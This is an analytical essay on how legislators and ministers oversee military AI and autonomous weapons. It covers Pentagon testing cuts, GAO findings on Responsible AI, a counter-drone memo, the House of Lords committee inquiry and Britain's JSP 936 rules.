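Soon after the cuts, the office's two previous directors, Douglas Schmidt and Nickolas Guertin, warned in *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* (2025) of weapons that look decisive but have a hidden flaw. An impressive demonstration or a contractor's report can make a system seem ready, they write, yet independent operational tests have repeatedly exposed serious faults that others missed. They are obviously attached to their old office, but they want its methods to change, with faster tests that use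 automation and simulation. They object that the Pentagon dismissed experienced people before reliable tools existed to replace them.

### Three people for responsible AI

The Pentagon has separate specialists for what it calls Responsible AI, its approach to making AI systems safe, trustworthy and lawful. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026), the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads this work, and the armed services and agencies carry it out. The office reported to the deputy defence secretary until August 2025 and now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, one of the officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development. This could bring the advice closer to the decision, or make the advisers less willing to criticise a project their superior supports.

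The office's Responsible AI Division had permission to fill ten posts, including one for an AI ethicist, and had filled three by February 2026. Officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the rest or increase staffing during the restructuring. By February, the Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI, or 126 for each member of the division, although the services also have their own responsible AI staff. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that officials thought the true number was probably higher.

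Military Times (2026) reports that by April 2026 the Pentagon had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its plan for responsible AI. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because other work, including guidance on generative AI, took priority. Officials, including some from the Joint Staff and Air Force, told auditors about problems during the gap that meetings might have helped solve. The council has resumed meeting but has no charter setting how often it must meet.

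GAO also surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon, including all the armed services within it, about one AI project each. The projects included software that recognises targets automatically. Respondents answered questions about the six Responsible AI tenets, a set of principles from a 2021 memo that covers matters such as oversight, testing and monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR report, and EconoTimes give the main answers:

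| Question about the project | Answers |
|---|---|
| Had the team identified risks in using it in operations? | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Did any of its requirements match the Responsible AI tenets? | 4 said none did |
| Would anyone continuously monitor its output after deployment? | 7 yes, 3 did not know |
| Had the organisation set up or begun setting up an oversight body in its guidance? | 9 of 10 had |

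A team that reports risks has at least looked for them, but a team that reports none may have a harmless project or may not have looked. The four teams whose requirements matched none of the tenets are a clearer cause for concern. Contractors build to the requirements, and testers check the product against them. If the requirements don't include monitoring, the contractor has little reason to build it in, and a tester could pass the weapon without it.

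Nine of the ten organisations had at least begun to create an oversight body on paper, but three respondents did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. A minister who asked only whether an oversight body existed would have been reassured in nearly every case.

Some specialists could not see inside the systems either. In Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an Air Force respondent said suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics, and a Marine Corps respondent said the Pentagon's tools for responsible AI were not available on classified systems. More technical staff would not solve these problems unless contracts gave them access to the suppliers' data and the tools worked on classified systems.

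GAO warned that ten projects cannot represent the whole department. Some were at an early stage, when a team might reasonably not have planned its monitoring yet. The survey dates from June to August 2025, so it predates the Pentagon's current AI strategy, adopted in January 2026. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets came in a memo and were never binding instructions. The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and to address the staff shortage, but had done neither by 22 October.

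### The case for speed

Hegseth defends these changes by arguing that people also die because of delays. In a November 2025 speech about a wider reform of how the Pentagon buys weapons, he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Acquisition risk is the chance that a programme wastes money or produces something that does not work. Operational risk is the danger troops face in battle, including the risk of fighting without a weapon they need. If the Pentagon spends three years perfecting a drone, soldiers go without it for that time, and the enemy may have learned to defeat it by the time it arrives.

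In January 2026 he applied the same reasoning to AI. He called military AI a race and said that the danger of moving too slowly outweighed "the impacts of imperfect alignment". In the strategy he issued that month, he told the department to measure how much new AI systems help it carry out its missions. He also wrote that Responsible AI means using models without their makers' restrictions on lawful military uses.

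The reformers are right that every review has drawbacks. A tester who demands another six months of trials never meets the soldier who might have lived if the weapon had come sooner. This is a kind of moral distance that critics of the armed forces seldom mention. Losses caused by delay are difficult to count, so an inquiry is much more likely to examine a weapon that killed the wrong people than one that arrived late.

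The trade works best when a failed weapon does nothing. If a cheap reconnaissance drone crashes, the Pentagon loses some money and can try another design. But an autonomous weapon can fail by attacking the wrong target, as Patriot did. Fielding such a weapon untested moves the risk from the Pentagon's budget to soldiers and civilians, so accepting more acquisition risk also increases operational risk.

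Officials deciding whether to delay a weapon for more testing need to know how likely the tests are to prevent a serious accident. Suppose, for example, that drones kill one person a month at a base, and a new automatic gun would prevent half of those deaths. Delaying the gun for six more months of testing would then lead to three more deaths. Suppose the tests might also reveal a fault that would otherwise cause the gun to shoot down an airliner with 100 people on board. The delay would save lives overall if the chance of finding the fault and preventing the disaster were greater than 3 per cent. Below that, fielding the gun at once would be better, unless soldiers could use it more safely while testing continued. Experienced testers are best able to estimate that chance.

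Schmidt and Guertin also argue that cutting tests can slow a system's adoption, which would defeat the reformers' own purpose, because commanders hesitate to use a system whose limits they don't know. They warn that troops may distrust an AI system that works or rely too much on one that doesn't.

### The counter-drone memo

Hegseth's signed memo of 28 September 2026 applies the reformers' reasoning to counter-drone weapons. Drones had been flying over American bases without permission, and commanders complained of slow approvals for the jammers, guns and other equipment that could stop them. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a reprint of the Pentagon's announcement, describes the new rules. Legal reviews of these weapons should generally take no more than ten days from when the lawyers receive the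 necessary information. Officials must treat delay as an operational risk. If they have not acted on a request within 30 days, the person who made it must notify Hegseth's office.

Any refusal must be explained in writing to the task force that leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work. ExecutiveGov adds that somebody has to sign the explanation. The announcement doesn't mention a similar duty to explain an approval.

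There is a fair argument for requiring reasons for refusals but not for approvals. An approval normally produces a safety review and a legal opinion, whereas an official could previously block a request by not answering it. Requiring reasons puts the refusal on record. But it also makes refusing more work than approving, and draws the attention of an organisation whose purpose is to get the equipment into use. A cautious reviewer with a real but hard-to-prove worry might therefore let the request through. Asking reviewers for a short signed statement whether they approve or refuse would remove this incentive and add little work.

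Other parts of the memo are cautious. It limits interim approvals to systems whose tests indicate a low or manageable risk. It does not change the rules for using counter-drone weapons or permit anyone to break the law. One of its principles is that buying or delivering a system counts as success only once operators can use it lawfully and safely, which is a better measure than the number delivered.

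Under the memo, officials must also reuse other organisations' test results, and the services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. This could save months of duplicate work, but it is riskier when conditions differ. A jammer that caused no trouble in the desert might interfere with aircraft near a city airport. Software can also change without any visible difference in the weapon, and deciding whether such a change is material is largely a technical judgement.

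The ten-day limit is probably long enough for a simple jammer that resembles ones the lawyers have already seen. It could be far too short for a gun that learned to recognise drones from examples, unless the lawyers can refuse to begin the ten days until they have proper test data. The wording seems to allow this, since the period starts when they have the "necessary information", but much depends on who decides what is necessary. A supervised gun that defends a base against drones would probably be exempt from the senior review under Directive 3000.09, which makes the ordinary legal and safety reviews more important.

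In November Hegseth issued a corrected version. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that it removed every reference to a deputy general counsel who was to give legal help and coordinate reviews before fielding. Completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the counter-drone task force's own legal adviser. The Pentagon did not explain the change. The change may have been meant only to simplify the chain of command, but it also removed a lawyer outside the task force from the process.

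The correction still treats approvals and refusals unequally. It requires officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. Over time this will produce a list of every time caution held up a weapon. Unless somebody also records interim approvals that went wrong and near misses with friendly aircraft, a future defence secretary who compares the two will have much better evidence of the problems caused by caution than of those caused by haste.

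### Autonomous Warfare Command

Two days after signing the counter-drone memo, Hegseth announced a plan to put the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters, Autonomous Warfare Command. A team called Project Agincourt is designing it. Vincent (2026) describes the timetable in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The team was to consult Congress about the new command's powers by the end of December 2026 and send President Trump a choice of commander by 7 January. The command should begin limited operations by 1 October 2027.

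Project Agincourt's chief executive is Owen West, a Marine Corps veteran and former Goldman Sachs energy trader who took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. His deputy, Max Strasiser, is a Navy SEAL who led the development of uncrewed boats and aircraft for a special operations unit. Neither man's background is in independent testing, so it is more important that someone outside the command can check its work.

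The command's approved mission is to help the armed forces and industry "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and to win the "cost exchange", which means destroying things that cost the enemy more than the weapons used against them. A minister can easily follow the figures for both aims, such as drones delivered per month or the price of a drone compared with that of the tank it destroyed, but these figures don't include people the drones attacked by mistake.

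It is still unsettled who would test the command's weapons. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that a bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee would create a similar command with its own budget and authority to run operational tests. The armed services already have their own test organisations, but the independent test office oversees them. If the new command buys drones quickly through routes that the office rarely covers, or if the office has too few people who understand the drones, the command could become the main judge of its own weapons.

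The president can create the command without a new law, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and the special budget and buying powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation. The Project Agincourt memo says that if Congress does not act, the defence secretary can delegate the powers he already has. Congress's best chance to insist on independent testing is therefore probably before October 2027, while the Pentagon still wants something from it.

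## Legislators and ministers without technical training

Most legislators and ministers cannot check a weapon's software themselves, so they depend on people who can. In 2023 the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the British Parliament, set up a committee to examine artificial intelligence in weapon systems. Its transcripts record how members without technical training questioned experts, and the government's reply shows how much such a committee can get from a better-informed ministry.

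### How the Lords questioned experts

Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023) reports that the committee heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions in ten months, and that some members seemed to have trouble with the technical concepts. Drone Wars UK is not neutral, since it campaigns for controls on autonomous weapons and gave evidence to the committee. But one member, Baroness Hodgson, said much the same about herself in a parliamentary debate, when she thanked better-informed colleagues for their patience with "people like me" (Hansard, 2024).

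The committee did know about defence. Lord Houghton had been head of the armed forces, Lord Browne defence secretary and Lord Hamilton a defence minister. The committee also had two specialist advisers, the computer scientist Muffy Calder of the University of Glasgow and Adrian Weller of the Alan Turing Institute.

Some of their best questions were about particular weapons. On 27 April, according to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Hamilton asked Verity Coyle of Amnesty International whether she would scrap Phalanx, a gun on Royal Navy ships that can fire at incoming missiles and aircraft without human intervention. Coyle said she wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that can target people, and that Phalanx was a different use of weaponry. Hamilton pointed out that an attacking aircraft would have a person in it. Coyle replied that missile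 control systems already operated under existing law. The chair, Lord Lisvane, understood her to mean that she would ban the gun. "If it is targeting humans, yes," she said. Hamilton needed no engineering knowledge to find this difficulty, which the Pentagon's rules avoid by treating a crewed aircraft as an object.

Mariarosaria Taddeo, a philosopher at the Oxford Internet Institute, suggested that the armed forces could detect enemy interference with a weapon's AI by running an identical copy under controlled conditions and comparing how the two behaved. Baroness Doocey repeated this in her own words to check that she had understood it. She thought it meant sending a second AI system into the field to make sure the first one hit its target. Because Doocey had checked, Taddeo could correct the misunderstanding, and Doocey said she now understood but wasn't sure she agreed.

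Such questions can expose a weak or confusing answer but cannot settle a disagreement between experts. Houghton told the Lords that the technical evidence on risks and timescales had varied so much that members still had a sense of "residual ignorance of some killer fact".

The experts also lacked some of the answers. In the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for 30 March, Charles Ovink of the UN's disarmament office doubted that anyone had a proven way to test systems that may respond differently each time they are given the same test. Lisvane asked Taddeo whether people could be less cautious if they understood these systems better. "Quite the contrary," she said, explaining that unpredictability is part of the technology and that experts are cautious because they know its limits. If she is right, a technically trained overseer would often learn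 that nobody can give the assurance they want.

### What the committee asked for and what it got

The committee's report, *Proceed with Caution*, published on 1 December 2023, concluded that people must control a weapon at every stage from design to use, since accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. The committee thought Parliament could oversee such weapons only if it had enough information, anticipated problems and could hold ministers to account. The committee was also worried about expertise inside the ministry, which needed AI staff to question suppliers' claims but paid them about half of what companies offered.

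The Ministry of Defence's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) followed in February. The table sets out six of the recommendations.

| Recommendation | Government's reply | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Define "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons | Refused, fearing that others would use a definition to argue for a ban | The ministry's AI rules describe autonomous systems in general, but for internal use |
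| Teach operators enough to override a weapon | Agreed, but said operators need to know less than engineers | The rules make someone in each organisation responsible for staff being qualified |
| Show Parliament that legal reviews work for weapons that keep learning, and set thresholds for a new review | Said a material change could call for a new review, but set no threshold | The rules require a new ethical risk assessment after material changes |
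| Publish annual spending on AI | Said AI was hard to separate from other costs | A minister told the Lords that AI research had cost more than £54 million in the last financial year |
| Give Parliament enough time and information | Agreed in principle, but offered no new procedure | The ministry published a summary of its progress in October 2025 |
| Publish the AI ethics panel's membership and minutes | Accepted | The ministry had published them by April 2024 |

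The government also declined to back a swift international agreement on lethal autonomous weapons, arguing that existing law was enough. According to Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI*, critics thought the reply only confirmed what the government had already decided to do. That is a little harsh, because the committee did get the ethics panel's minutes published. But the ministry conceded least on the recommendations that would have given Parliament a new way to check its work. Lisvane complained that the ministry had accepted parliamentary accountability without showing how it would achieve it.

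The committee's knowledge also went out of date quickly. In April 2024, less than five months after the report, Lord Mitchell pointed out that it mentioned the chip designer Nvidia in only one footnote and the weapons maker Anduril not at all. He said the government had ignored his push for a formal mechanism to keep the report up to date, and the minister who answered him in the debate did not propose one. The committee had been a special inquiry for 2023 only, so its members could no longer summon officials to ask about progress.

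### The senior officers named under JSP 936

*Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, sets out the Ministry of Defence's detailed rules. It requires each major defence organisation to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. This officer must ensure that all the organisation's AI projects have evidence of ethical and responsible development and use, and that staff identify and manage any trade-off between ethical risk and military effectiveness. When developers hand a system over to its users, the officer on the receiving side must understand and accept the risk. Each organisation's executive board also sends an annual statement, backed by auditable evidence, to the ministry's second permanent secretary, a senior civil servant.

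Who must approve a project depends on how serious its ethical risk is. Organisations can approve minor and moderate risks themselves, while major ones go to department-wide bodies. The second permanent secretary approves severe and critical risks, and ministers become involved only by exception.

This system's rating could mislead a minister because it describes the risk that would remain if all the safeguards worked as intended. The order to keep Patriot launchers on standby would have looked like a strong safeguard on paper, but it failed to save the F-18 in 2003. A minister could ask what the rating would be if the main safeguard failed.

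JSP 936 accepts that a particular decision by a machine-learning system may be impossible to explain, and holds that the system's performance is what matters. But it also asks for evidence about how developers got their results. They must keep the data used for training, testing and final verification separate, and where possible should collect the verification data separately. Fresh photographs from other places would probably have revealed that the imaginary truck-sorting software had learned to recognise army bases.

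The senior officers are also non-technical overseers. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) lists 17 organisations that have appointed one and describes the role as "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical". The officers do not test or certify systems, and they can delegate some of their responsibilities to experts. But the report finds that the greatest challenge in all their statements was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people. The officers are therefore accountable for judgements that depend on staff who are in short supply.

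Naming an officer still has some value, because a parliamentary committee investigating a British mistake like the one at Minab would know whom to call first. But the officer could be blamed for a fault that only an engineer could have seen. It is too early to say which will happen more often. The 2025 report is the ministry's assessment of itself, and gives no example of a senior officer stopping or changing a weapon. JSP 936 also calls itself in many ways an "aiming point", because many of the tools it relies on are still in development.

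### A budget 244 times larger

In the United States, proposed spending has grown much faster than the rules. In May 2026, a Senate subcommittee on emerging threats discussed a request to raise funding for the Pentagon's autonomous weapons group, known as DAWG, from $225 million to $55 billion, about 244 times as much. Military Times reports that Joni Ernst, a Republican senator, said policy had to grow with the money and "this is where we probably lag behind". She worried that the Pentagon was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace not contemplated when Directive 3000.09 was written.

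Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, replied that the policy "absolutely needs updating". But he and Ernst may have wanted different updates. Michael cited more capable weapons, more capable enemies, and lessons the Pentagon had learned in Iran. He expected the policy to distinguish between levels of risk and to change more often. His reasons could justify either stricter or looser rules, and a senator could find out which he wanted by asking which requirements he would add or remove.

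Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, said private companies should not decide the rules and that Congress should set "left and right limits". Ernst had spotted the problem by comparing a budget with an old directive, which anyone on the subcommittee could have done. Setting the limits requires more help, because someone must turn them into tests that a weapon can pass or fail.

### Where legislators can get technical help

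Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on technology, and stopped funding it in 1995. The office had a board with equal numbers from both parties, and it usually set out options instead of recommending one. In 1988 its analysts examined the software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned shield against nuclear missiles. Nobody could fully test the system without a nuclear war, and the analysts warned of a significant chance that it would fail catastrophically the first time it was needed. Congress kept funding the programme at less than the administration requested, as it had before the warning, so it is hard to tell whether the warning had any effect.

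Since 2019, GAO has had a dedicated science and technology team that assesses new technologies and supports its audits, partly replacing the old office. Legislators can also turn to committee staff, who know the budgets and officials well but have many programmes to cover. The staff who compared the Air Force's truck claims in Laos with the size of the enemy's fleet made a useful check without any engineering, but the same method could not have found the clock error in the Patriot missile system.

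The Lords committee's staff included a policy adviser and a specialist in the law of war, and its two scientific advisers helped throughout the inquiry. Mitchell thought the ministry needed such help too. He said that civil servants used to buying from traditional arms companies would struggle with Silicon Valley's software firms, and that "we need translators".

### The case for non-technical control

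The decision to use force is mainly about values. An engineer can estimate how often a weapon will mistake a farmer for a soldier, but has no special authority to say how many farmers' lives are worth risking to protect a patrol. Elected politicians have at least some authority to decide this, and voters can remove them. The House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023) calls for "democratic endorsement" of autonomous weapons for similar reasons.

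Experts may also come to share the interests of the programmes that employ them, as the Army officials and Raytheon staff who assessed Patriot's record in 1991 probably did. Independent experts are hard to find even outside the programmes. Both academics who appeared before the Lords on 27 April held ethics fellowships connected with Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's laboratory, though Taddeo was still among the more critical witnesses. The ministry's *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025) list her on its AI ethics panel, along with Peter Lee, who interviewed the Reaper crews.

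Politicians can be captured by the institutions they oversee. Houghton declared that he advised three companies with an interest in military AI. He also said that the committee had come to see how well civilised armed forces already regulate lethal force, and that military professionals had confirmed that people would nearly always make the deciding choice where law or ethics was at stake. Those professionals may have been right, but the committee was relying partly on the people it was meant to scrutinise.

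The last argument is that no one person understands a whole weapon. Taddeo told the committee that many engineers contribute to an AI system and that they change over time. Some of the relevant knowledge isn't about computing. In the 2024 debate Earl Attlee, who had served in the army, imagined a drone finding enemy armoured vehicles parked in the open in a tight square, without camouflage, while their crews sat round campfires some distance away. A competent officer who had read that the enemy's morale was collapsing would realise that the unit had given up. The drone might detect only a group of tanks. A machine-learning specialist might not think to test for this, so technical training alone would not have been enough.

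This case is strong on who should set the limits but weaker on how they would find out whether a weapon stays within them.

### The case for technical knowledge

Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that broad principles cannot control weapons that depend on machine learning. Like Patriot's automatic mode, such systems can be brittle, performing much worse in conditions unlike their training data, even when the difference would seem irrelevant to a person. If developers train a targeting system on many landscapes but then repeatedly adjust it to do well in trials in temperate Europe, it may become worse at recognising targets in the tropics, even though its training data included tropical images. An overseer who knew only that the training data was varied and the trials successful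 would have little reason to suspect a problem.

They also argue that people who write rules without technical knowledge leave out what matters. Directive 3000.09 does not say how large a software update must be before the weapon needs a new review. Campaigners' demand for "meaningful human control" has no agreed measure either. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want AI researchers to help define tests under unfamiliar conditions, audits of failures and monitoring after deployment. They would apply stricter oversight to any system that meets two criteria:

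- It cannot work without machine learning, and so carries risks such as misidentifying targets or getting worse after deployment.
- The machine learning contributes to decisions or advice about lethal force, whether or not a person oversees it.

The second criterion improves on rules that apply only to autonomous weapons, because it includes decision-support systems such as Lavender. But the first would probably exclude the Patriot of 2003, whose conventional software misclassified the Tornado. The false record at Minab was a human error. Overseers who concentrated on machine learning could miss both kinds of failure.

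The paper argues from existing research and does not test whether technically informed rules work better. Its authors also have interests to protect, as the title suggests, and two of its five proposals deal mainly with shielding civilian AI research from military use and attack. The paper calls Britain's 2024 guidance, JSP 936, a promising start and credits it with red lines, but the guidance explicitly declines to list which systems are acceptable.

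The two cases conflict less than they seem to. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want experts to help define what counts as "sufficient oversight", but they do not ask legislators to become engineers, and part of that question is political. Researchers can measure a targeting system's error rate in fog, but a minister should decide whether 2 per cent is too high and defend the choice in public.

### Training, advisers and testers

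Training is the easiest remedy to introduce. More than half of Britain's defence organisations have started AI ethics guidance and training, and the Ministry of Defence offers development teams a pack of playing cards with questions to consider. An official who has learned that AI systems can fail in unfamiliar conditions will know to ask where a weapon was tested. But training does not give officials access to the test data, and a short course could make some of them overconfident. The ministry reports how widely it has introduced training, but not whether the training has changed any official's decisions.

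Embedded advisers can do more, because they can read the test report and explain what is missing. Mitchell suggested borrowing staff from private companies, which would ease the shortage but might leave an engineer judging an employer's product. Britain's ethics panel avoids some of this conflict of interest by including critics such as Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36. The ministry says the panel was instrumental in developing its ethical principles, so outside advice seems to have influenced policy, but there is no public evidence that it has changed a decision about a particular weapon. In 2024 the panel's chair was the second permanent secretary, who also approves the most serious AI risks, so its members were advising someone with a stake in their conclusions.

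Independent testing has the best evidence in its favour. In August 1985 Caspar Weinberger, the American defence secretary and a lawyer by training, cancelled the Sergeant York, a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun on which the Army had spent about $1.8 billion. Realistic trials had shown that it was little better than existing defences, and the Pentagon's new independent test office had judged it ineffective. Weinberger could make this decision without understanding the radar, as long as he had a result from people outside the programme and was willing to act on it.

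Testing protects the public only if testers look for the right failures. The Sergeant York's main fault was that it did not protect troops well, which an army has strong reason to look for. A weapon that hits its targets but also kills civilians could pass similar trials. Legislators would have to insist that testers measure harm to civilians and report it to the legislature as well as to the minister. The American test office already reports to Congress, though with far fewer staff than before. In Britain, the annual statements under JSP 936 go to a civil servant, and Parliament sees a summary that the ministry writes.
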